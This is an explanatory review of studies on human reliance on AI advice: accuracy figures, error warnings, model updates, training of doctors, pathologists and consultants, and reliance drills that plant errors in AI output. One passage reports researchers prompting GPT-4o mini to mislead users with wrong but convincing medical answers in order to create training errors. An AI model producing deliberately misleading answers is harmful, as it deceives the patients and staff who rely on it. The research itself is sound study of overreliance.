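*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no experiment had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance helps people use its recommendations. There was already good evidence that this information changes how often people follow the recommendations. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some read that the model had been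 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone received the same 40 predictions from the model.

People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others did. After 20 cases, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. Before this feedback, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Afterward, it explained about 1%.

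Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. When it had been right on only 55% of them, people who had read that it was 90% accurate no longer followed it measurably more than people who had read 60%. They still followed it more than people who had read 50%.

In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compared the model's performance with their own. In the first experiment, even people told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had got 80% of 20 cases right. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on those cases, so most learned that it was better than they were. However, when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% got only 55% right, people who had done even worse did not start to follow it more.

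Yin and colleagues did not separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, so their results don't show whether a performance figure helps people choose which advice to accept.

### A warning on the case itself

A breakdown by type of case might help with that choice. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested one in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 online workers who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. On each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 had advice from a mock AI, and about 25 had the same advice plus "behavior descriptions", which gave the AI's accuracy on certain types of case. Both groups with the AI read that it was 90% accurate overall.

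Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 that came from two groups where it was weak, such as very short reviews or reviews with many exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared on those 10 cases, so people didn't have to remember a table or work out which row applied.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI with descriptions did not do reliably better overall than people who had the AI without them, which is the comparison that tests the descriptions. They did do better than people working alone. On the satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time, the three groups scored about the same.

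The descriptions clearly helped only with two similar woodpecker species, where the AI was wrong in four of five cases. People who had only the AI's advice did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed this harm. People could also use the description to work out the likely right answer, because it identified the two species the AI confused.

The descriptions of the reviews gave only the AI's accuracy as a percentage. Each review was either genuine or fake, so people who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its verdict and been right 80% of the time. Participants would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right if they had followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its verdict on the other ten, compared with 22 if they had always followed it. They did no better on those ten reviews with the descriptions than without. Cabrera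 and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI, and they recommend using the descriptions to tell users what to do.

On ordinary cases, people who saw the descriptions relied on the AI more on average than people who didn't, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and the two groups gave similar trust ratings. Cabrera and colleagues still conclude that the descriptions increased reliance in these cases, because the AI's errors seemed confined to known groups. If so, this would be an important advantage over a general warning.

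The images were also easier to sort than they would be in real use. Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups of birds and satellite images by their correct labels, so seeing a description gave people a clue to the answer. A working system would have to decide when to show a warning without knowing the answer.

### Accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a real model to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. A second model, a decision tree, grouped people according to where the first tended to make errors. Participants saw the first model's accuracy for "similar individuals" but were not told what made those individuals similar.

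The 272 participants did ten practice cases and 40 test cases, and learned after each one whether their decision was right.

| What people saw besides the facts | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

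Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without the AI. Behzad and colleagues did not test whether showing the AI's accuracy on similar people led to higher scores than showing the prediction alone. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the 2.5-point gap could be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

Behzad and colleagues found clearer effects on which predictions people accepted. Suppose 70% of people would follow a prediction shown alone. The reported odds imply that adding the accuracy on similar people would change that share as follows.

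| The AI's prediction | Share who would follow it |
| --- | --- |
| Right | 84% |
| Wrong, with a below-average accuracy figure | 56% |
| Wrong, with an above-average accuracy figure | 81% |

The overall figure of 80% instead raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, although the increase for wrong ones was not statistically reliable. In signal-detection terms, the overall figure changed people's bias, while the breakdown made them more sensitive to some errors and less sensitive to others.

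Behzad and colleagues chose the test cases so that half of the AI's eight errors had misleadingly high figures. In real use, that share depends on how well the categories separate good answers from bad ones. Stringham and colleagues found only one clearly weak group of maths questions for GPT-4o, which contained about 11% of the model's errors. A dashboard for that model could make people more careful with those errors but less careful with the rest.

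Showing users the AI's confidence had much the same effects as showing them how accurate it was for similar people. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing accuracy calibrated trust slightly better, but the differences between the two groups were not significant.

### Human accuracy and serious errors

Users can't judge from a figure of 62% whether to rely on the AI unless they know how well they would do on the same kind of case. Mozannar and colleagues' template for the human-AI card has a row for this comparison, but the road-image card gave human accuracy only as an overall average.

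That average may also have misled people. The card showed the AI six points ahead of people, but in the experiment the two were about equally accurate. Participants who believed the card would have had too little confidence in their own judgement. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make predictions before they use a model, so they learn how good they are at the task. An employer could do this during onboarding and show each person's results next to the AI's.

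Accuracy also gives a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose the same weight. The invented results below show how this could lead an employer to the wrong decision.

| Results on 200 policy questions | Assistant | Staff alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 190 | 180 |
| Minor errors | 4 | 19 |
| Serious errors | 6 | 1 |
| Total cost, if a serious error costs 20 times as much as a minor one | 124 | 39 |

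The assistant is right more often, but its errors do three times as much harm. A dashboard that showed only the accuracy rates, 95% against 90%, would encourage staff to accept the assistant's answers when they should check them or answer the questions themselves. Cabrera and colleagues advise describing only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant warnings.

### How many cases are enough?

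An accuracy of 80% could come from ten cases or from thousands. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Right answers | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
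| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If staff are right 75% of the time on their own, even 200 cases leave a little doubt about whether the AI is better.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that designers show a running tally, such as eight out of ten answers verified in the current session, along with the number of examples behind it. They hope this would help people who revise their expectations too slowly, but they did not test it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, people gave a lot of weight to results from just 20 cases, so a tally could also make users react to chance variation. Showing the interval might prevent this.

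The problem gets worse as the dashboard lists more task types. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten task types, and an employer tests it on 20 cases of each. There is a 60% chance that at least one type will score 65% or lower, and about an even chance that at least one will score 95% or higher. Staff would then learn to avoid the system on one task and trust it on another, although it is equally accurate on both. Testing 200 cases of each type would largely solve this, but would mean marking 2,000 answers. An employer who can't mark that many could start with a few broad types and split one only when there are enough results.

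Measuring rare, serious errors requires even larger samples. If a system makes no serious errors in 200 cases, the upper end of the interval is still 1.9%, or 19 in 1,000 cases.

### Who marks the answers?

Anyone with the original, unblurred photograph can check whether it contains a traffic light, but two experienced people may disagree about whether a summary left out something important. If they disagree on one summary in ten, a difference of three points between two types of report means little. An employer could have two people mark part of the sample independently and publish how often they disagreed. Where possible, markers should also work out their own answer first, since they are as likely as other users to accept a plausible mistake.

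The supplier's figures are a poor substitute for an employer's own test. Yin and colleagues point out that the data used to evaluate a model may be very different from the cases it handles in real use. A model can also look better than it is if its developers test it on its training data. Behzad and colleagues' model was right on 90% of the cases in its training data but only 80% of new ones.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest that quality-assurance staff, subject specialists or the users themselves could write descriptions of an AI's behaviour. Users could report failures and vote on each other's reports. User reports are a good way to discover weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common a weakness is, because people don't report errors they fail to notice and rarely report successes. The dashboard's figures should therefore come from a random sample, and the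 reports could help decide which types of case to measure next.

### When the model changes

Developers can't always fix a weakness they know about. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that fixing one problem often made a model fail in unrelated ways. An update may therefore improve a system overall but make it worse at something its users had learned to trust it to do.

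Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argue that such an update can make a team of people and AI less accurate, even when the AI itself improves. Invented figures for an assistant that does two kinds of job equally often show how this can happen.

| Job | Assistant before update | Assistant after update | Staff alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
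| Summarising reports | 90% | 85% | 88% |
| Adding up tables | 60% | 95% | 88% |

Before the update, staff do best by using the assistant for summaries and adding up the tables themselves, which gives 89% accuracy. The update raises the assistant's average from 75% to 90%, but staff accuracy falls to 86.5% if they keep dividing the work the same way and rises to 91.5% only if they swap the two jobs. Staff who remember the assistant's old mistakes with tables will be slow to swap, and an outdated dashboard would make them think they were right.

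Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods, tested on data from three high-stakes fields, did not produce updates compatible with users' experience. They propose penalising a new model during training for errors that the old one did not make, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for consistency. Employers who buy access to a chatbot usually have no such choice and have to test each new version.

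*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses "update opacity", users' difficulty understanding what an update has changed. It reports that people working with a model can perform substantially worse after an update, then recover as they learn how the new version behaves. It also warns that users may defer to the newest version because they assume it is better. The experiment by Pareek and colleagues supports this concern, since trust rose when a message announced an update that had not taken place.

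Some evidence suggests that people start afresh with a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. The wording of their requests became more consistent as they used GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 it varied about as much as a typical beginner's. The days after an update may therefore be a good time for a short course. But these people had knowingly chosen to switch, and varied wording doesn't show that they reconsidered which answers to trust.

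A dashboard should state which version its figures describe and start a new count when the version changes. Suppose an assistant got 160 of 200 cases right before an update and 10 of 20 right after it. A combined tally would show 77%, close to the old 80%. The new cases alone show 50%, with an interval of 30% to 70%, which is enough to warn staff that something has gone wrong.

### Reading figures and practising on cases

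A dashboard can summarise far more cases than anyone could practise on. A trainee would need 200 cases to learn one task's accuracy rate with the precision shown in the last row of the interval table, and 2,000 to learn the rates for ten tasks. Correcting a dashboard figure is also easier than rerunning a training course.

Practice may still add something to the card. Among people who had all read it, the IntegrAI lessons raised accuracy on the road images but not on the exam questions. The gain may not have come from practice, because the lessons also included information not on the card. Cabrera and colleagues' results suggest that a description can work without practice, at least when it is shown with the case and points to another answer.

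None of these experiments compared the two methods fairly, which would require giving people the same facts in both forms. One group could read that an assistant is right on 60% of tables with subtotals, a second could work through ten such tables and learn that the assistant got six right, and a third could do both. Researchers would then count how many right and wrong totals each group accepted, immediately and a month later.

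A dashboard can teach people how often to expect an error, but they may not recognise one when it occurs. Some users of AFIRA opened every reading they needed and still followed its wrong diagnosis. A low accuracy figure would not have shown them what a contradiction looks like. An employer could link each row of the dashboard to a failure that staff had practised on. Someone who saw a low figure for tables with subtotals could then look again at the table in which the assistant counted some costs twice.

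## What happens when professionals are trained for AI at work?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online workers with little at stake. Professionals know their subject, so they should find an AI's mistakes easier to spot. But they also work under time pressure, on cases where a mistake can hurt someone, and they may get few chances to find out that the AI was wrong.

### What pathologists wanted to know

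Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted reasons for each prediction, but they also wanted to know from the start what the system was good and bad at, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and what its "point of view" was, such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

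The interviews alone don't show that such an introduction works, because people may ask for information that doesn't improve their decisions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group then wrote one for a real system. The group found that pathologists couldn't work out from standard performance figures how to use the AI, partly because they didn't know their own accuracy on each type of case.

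The developers therefore compared the AI with pathologists working alone. The AI was especially useful for telling the lowest grade of cancer from the next one up, where pathologists tended to grade too high. The introduction advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it had chosen the lower one. Unlike some rows of the card in the road-image study, this advice depends only on things users know when they need it, which are their own first impression and the AI's answer.

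The introduction also warned about errors that no pathologist would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. It explained that the AI matches visual patterns and has no knowledge of biology. A few participants said that knowing the AI's limitations made its errors less startling. One said they would have trusted the AI's grades less without the background information.

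Twenty pathologists read the introduction, then graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks. They received a short summary of the material each week. Of the 17 who completed a survey at the end, nine mentioned the advice about the two grades. Cai and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of the other eight.

| Group | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
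| Mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% |

The groups were about equally accurate without the AI, so general skill probably doesn't explain why they differed when using it. But people who remember the advice may also pay more attention to the AI's output. Cai and colleagues also made the comparison only after seeing the results. Everyone received the introduction, so the study can't show how pathologists would have done without it. The advice people found most useful was about a strength of the AI. It encouraged them to rely on the AI more in one situation, which a course covering only failures would not have done.

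### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Knowing a subject well gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

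| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, but the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ones more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents, who judged written descriptions of breast-imaging cases. The AI's estimates swayed the more senior residents less, though the sample was too small to say by how much.

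Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, which amounted to a polished demonstration, so the experiment can't show whether a different introduction would have helped. To test this, researchers could replace two of the ten with wrong suggestions for half of the radiologists, tell that half about the errors straight away, and compare how the two groups handled the remaining 40.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

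Training in AI might add something that medical experience doesn't. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the other half's unaltered. Three other doctors, who didn't know each participant's group, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

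Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Doctors didn't have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

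Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations made doctors' diagnoses worse through automation bias. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so some of the difference may come from missing out on good advice rather than following bad advice. Suppose doctors would have scored 57% on the three flawed cases without ChatGPT and 85% with correct advice. If they had recognised and ignored every error, they would still have scored 28 points less than the comparison group. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much each cause contributed.

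An earlier trial suggests that the benefit of good advice can be this large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* studied 60 doctors in Pakistan who had also taken AI training, and randomly gave some of them access to a language model. Those with access averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors may have rejected or left out some of its correct advice, which would be under-reliance. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it rewarded lists of evidence and next steps, which a language model produces easily.

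Neither trial shows whether the training worked, because all of the doctors had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost just as much from the flawed recommendations, or more. The course taught doctors to evaluate AI output critically, but that is different from practice in which people accept a wrong diagnosis and then find out. In a smaller study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. They still didn't reliably recognize whether the chatbot's influence was helpful or harmful.

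### Warnings for doctors who have already trained

A warning attached to each case may help doctors who have already had general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models by different developers. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

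The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, because only the traffic light showed which recommendations to doubt. But the trial tested them together, so this is a guess based on the research on dashboards. Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more reliable than it is. A model that would have diagnosed the case correctly can easily detect an altered answer. But when an error arises naturally, several models may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green on a wrong diagnosis.

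Doctors using a good system would also see errors in far fewer than half of cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120, about one in 44. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Even if all 120 AI errors had misled pathologists who would otherwise have been right, about four times as many readings would have improved as worsened. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same case twice, and a few serious errors can outweigh many small gains. Still, a course for these pathologists would have to make them better at catching the one wrong answer in 44 without losing much of the benefit from the other 43.

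### Consultants who learned to write better prompts

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a model gives better answers.

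About half of the consultants developed ideas for new products, which GPT-4 was good at. Their average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with both GPT-4 and the overview. The other consultants worked on a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen this problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

| Group | Correct solutions | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
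| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompt overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Consultants who received the overview were right least often, but they finished fastest and wrote the most coherent answers. A manager who read their work without checking the figures might have thought the training had worked.

The evidence that the overview itself did harm is weaker. If the overview made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance of a gap as large as the one between 71% and 60%, based on a simple calculation from the reported figures. The evidence of a gap between either AI group and the consultants without AI is much stronger.

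The results fit what we would expect if the overview made people use GPT-4 more, or more confidently, whatever the task. That helped a little where GPT-4 was strong and may have hurt where it was weak. In signal-detection terms, this would be a change in bias rather than sensitivity, although the main results don't show which parts of GPT-4's output people accepted. Newer models would probably solve this particular problem, but every model does some tasks worse than its users expect. An employer who teaches staff only how to get more out of a model may make them less careful on those tasks.

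The consultants were also working in their own field, on tasks that senior colleagues had modelled on their daily work. Their expertise didn't enable them to predict that GPT-4 would do well on one task and badly on the other.

### When no answer key exists

Some professionals can check an AI's work more easily than others. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up a case a chatbot cited. But a social worker who decides whether to investigate a report of child abuse may never find out whether the decision was right.

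*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a child welfare agency whose staff had used a risk-prediction tool, the AFST, for more than five years. Staff were mainly concerned with whether a child was in danger in the near future, but the tool predicted much later events that were only indirect measures of risk. A prediction could therefore be accurate by the developers' standard and still be a poor guide for the staff's decisions. The researchers asked staff to help design training, including what it should teach and how to measure its success.

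In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose a different goal for training in such jobs. They call it critical use, which means weighing the AI's prediction against relevant knowledge that the AI doesn't have. For example, a tool might give a family a low risk score because few official records mention the family, while the caller describes a fresh injury. A worker who understands what the score leaves out has a reason to override it, but that reason doesn't apply when the caller reports nothing new.

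In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's risk predictions. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations show that they used the written accounts in the reports, which the AI could not use.

This is encouraging for training that uses realistic cases, but the participants weren't social workers and their decisions didn't affect real families. Deciding as experienced workers do is also a weaker standard than deciding well, since experienced workers can share a mistaken habit. When nobody knows the right answer, a trainer may have no better standard, but can at least check whether trainees' reasons for overriding the AI are relevant to the case.

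### Reliance drills

Training before work begins can't show how people behave months later, when they are busy and the AI has usually been right. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing this during work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into a worker's AI output and sees whether the worker catches it. The organisation then tells the worker what happened and explains the lesson. Companies already do something similar when they send their staff fake scam emails.

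One of their examples is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients. Hunter and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The organisation chooses an error that matters but isn't too obvious, such as a small piece of wrong medical information.
2. It assesses the risk. The email system could block any message sent during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a reply is urgent.
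3. It plants the error, perhaps in one email in every thousand.
4. It checks for harm and talks to the doctor afterwards, partly to make sure that the doctor doesn't become too sceptical of the AI.
5. It helps anyone who missed the error, first with a warning and later, if necessary, with a course.

These drills have two advantages over a course full of failures. They happen among ordinary cases, so they barely change how often staff see errors, and they can give staff a harmless first failure. A harmless first failure is useful because, in the Berlin experiment on missed faults, the untrained group caught up only after a first real failure.

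The drills are much less useful for judging individuals. A doctor who sends 30 such emails a day, 220 days a year, would get about seven drills a year. A careful doctor who catches 90% of planted errors would have about an even chance of missing at least one of the seven, while a careless one who catches 70% would have about a one-in-three chance of catching the first three. An employer would learn more by combining the results of a whole department, and would have less reason to punish anyone.

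A drill also measures only overreliance. A doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch would pass every drill, but the assistant would save no time. The organisation should also count how often staff reject or rewrite drafts that were fine.

The choice of errors used in training also matters. Hunter and colleagues show that instructing GPT-4o mini to mislead the user can make it give a wrong answer to a medical question, with a short, convincing explanation. This is an easy way to produce examples, but they may not resemble the errors the system makes without such instructions. Staff could learn to notice planted errors while still missing natural ones. Mistakes the system made in earlier work, shown with the correct answers, would be safer teaching material.

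### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport security has long used this kind of practice. Threat image projection software adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. Screeners therefore practice on objects they might otherwise never see and get feedback within seconds.

Two differences limit the comparison with office AI. A screener is only looking for threats, while a doctor answering emails is trying to help a patient and clear an inbox. And an ordinary threat image tests whether the screener can find a weapon, not whether they will overrule a machine. To test reliance at an airport, the software would have to add a weapon to the image of a bag that an automated detector marks as safe.

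The screening drills are safe because the fictional weapon is never in the bag, so nothing dangerous passes through if the screener misses it. A planted error in a patient's email or a legal contract could cause harm unless a safeguard stops it from being sent. Hunter and colleagues advise against drills in live work where errors could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, and recommend a separate training environment. That training is less realistic, because people may check more carefully when they know they are in a simulator.

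Staff can agree to drills without knowing when each will happen, but they should know who will see the results and whether a missed error could affect their pay or job. Otherwise, Hunter and colleagues warn, drills may make people anxious or lead them to use unmonitored AI tools from the internet. Drills also affect patients and clients, who may wait longer for a reply even when nothing goes wrong.

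Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills but do not report running one. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. They also suggest an optional fourth group that would meet the planted errors without being told about them. That group would be well worth including because people in earlier experiments learned little from a chatbot's errors when nobody pointed them out. A one-hour test with students would not show whether drills change what doctors do in a busy clinic.

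### How long training lasts

Among these studies, the pathologists' introduction gives the best clue about how well people remember their training, and the result isn't reassuring. After eight weeks of weekly summaries, only nine of 17 people mentioned the most useful piece of advice. Some of the others may have remembered it without mentioning it, and some may not have read the summaries. One participant thought in hindsight that they should have reread the material after a couple of weeks of using the AI.

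Another found the material hard to absorb before seeing how the AI worked in practice. This suggests keeping the first session short and returning to the details once people have used the system on real cases. Cai and colleagues recommend building reminders into the software that appear when people need them. For the pathologists, the advice could appear whenever the AI chooses the lowest grade, so that it works like a case-by-case warning and depends much less on memory.

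Because everyone received the weekly summaries, the study can't show whether they helped. To find out, an employer could give everyone the same course, send reminders to a randomly chosen half, and test both halves on new outputs, some right and some wrong, after one week, two months and a year. Reminders probably matter most for rare failures, since ordinary work reminds people of the common ones. Drivers in the cruise-control studies forgot the limitations they never encountered. Employers also have to revise the reminders when an update changes the system's weaknesses.

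### What EU law asks

From February 2025, the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they could to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, so employers should check the current text of Article 4. Article 14, which Hunter and colleagues give as a legal reason to test for overreliance, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on their output automatically. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would begin no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Neither article, as originally passed, requires practice with a system's failures, and a lecture on automation bias would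 not show an employer whether staff would catch a wrong answer.
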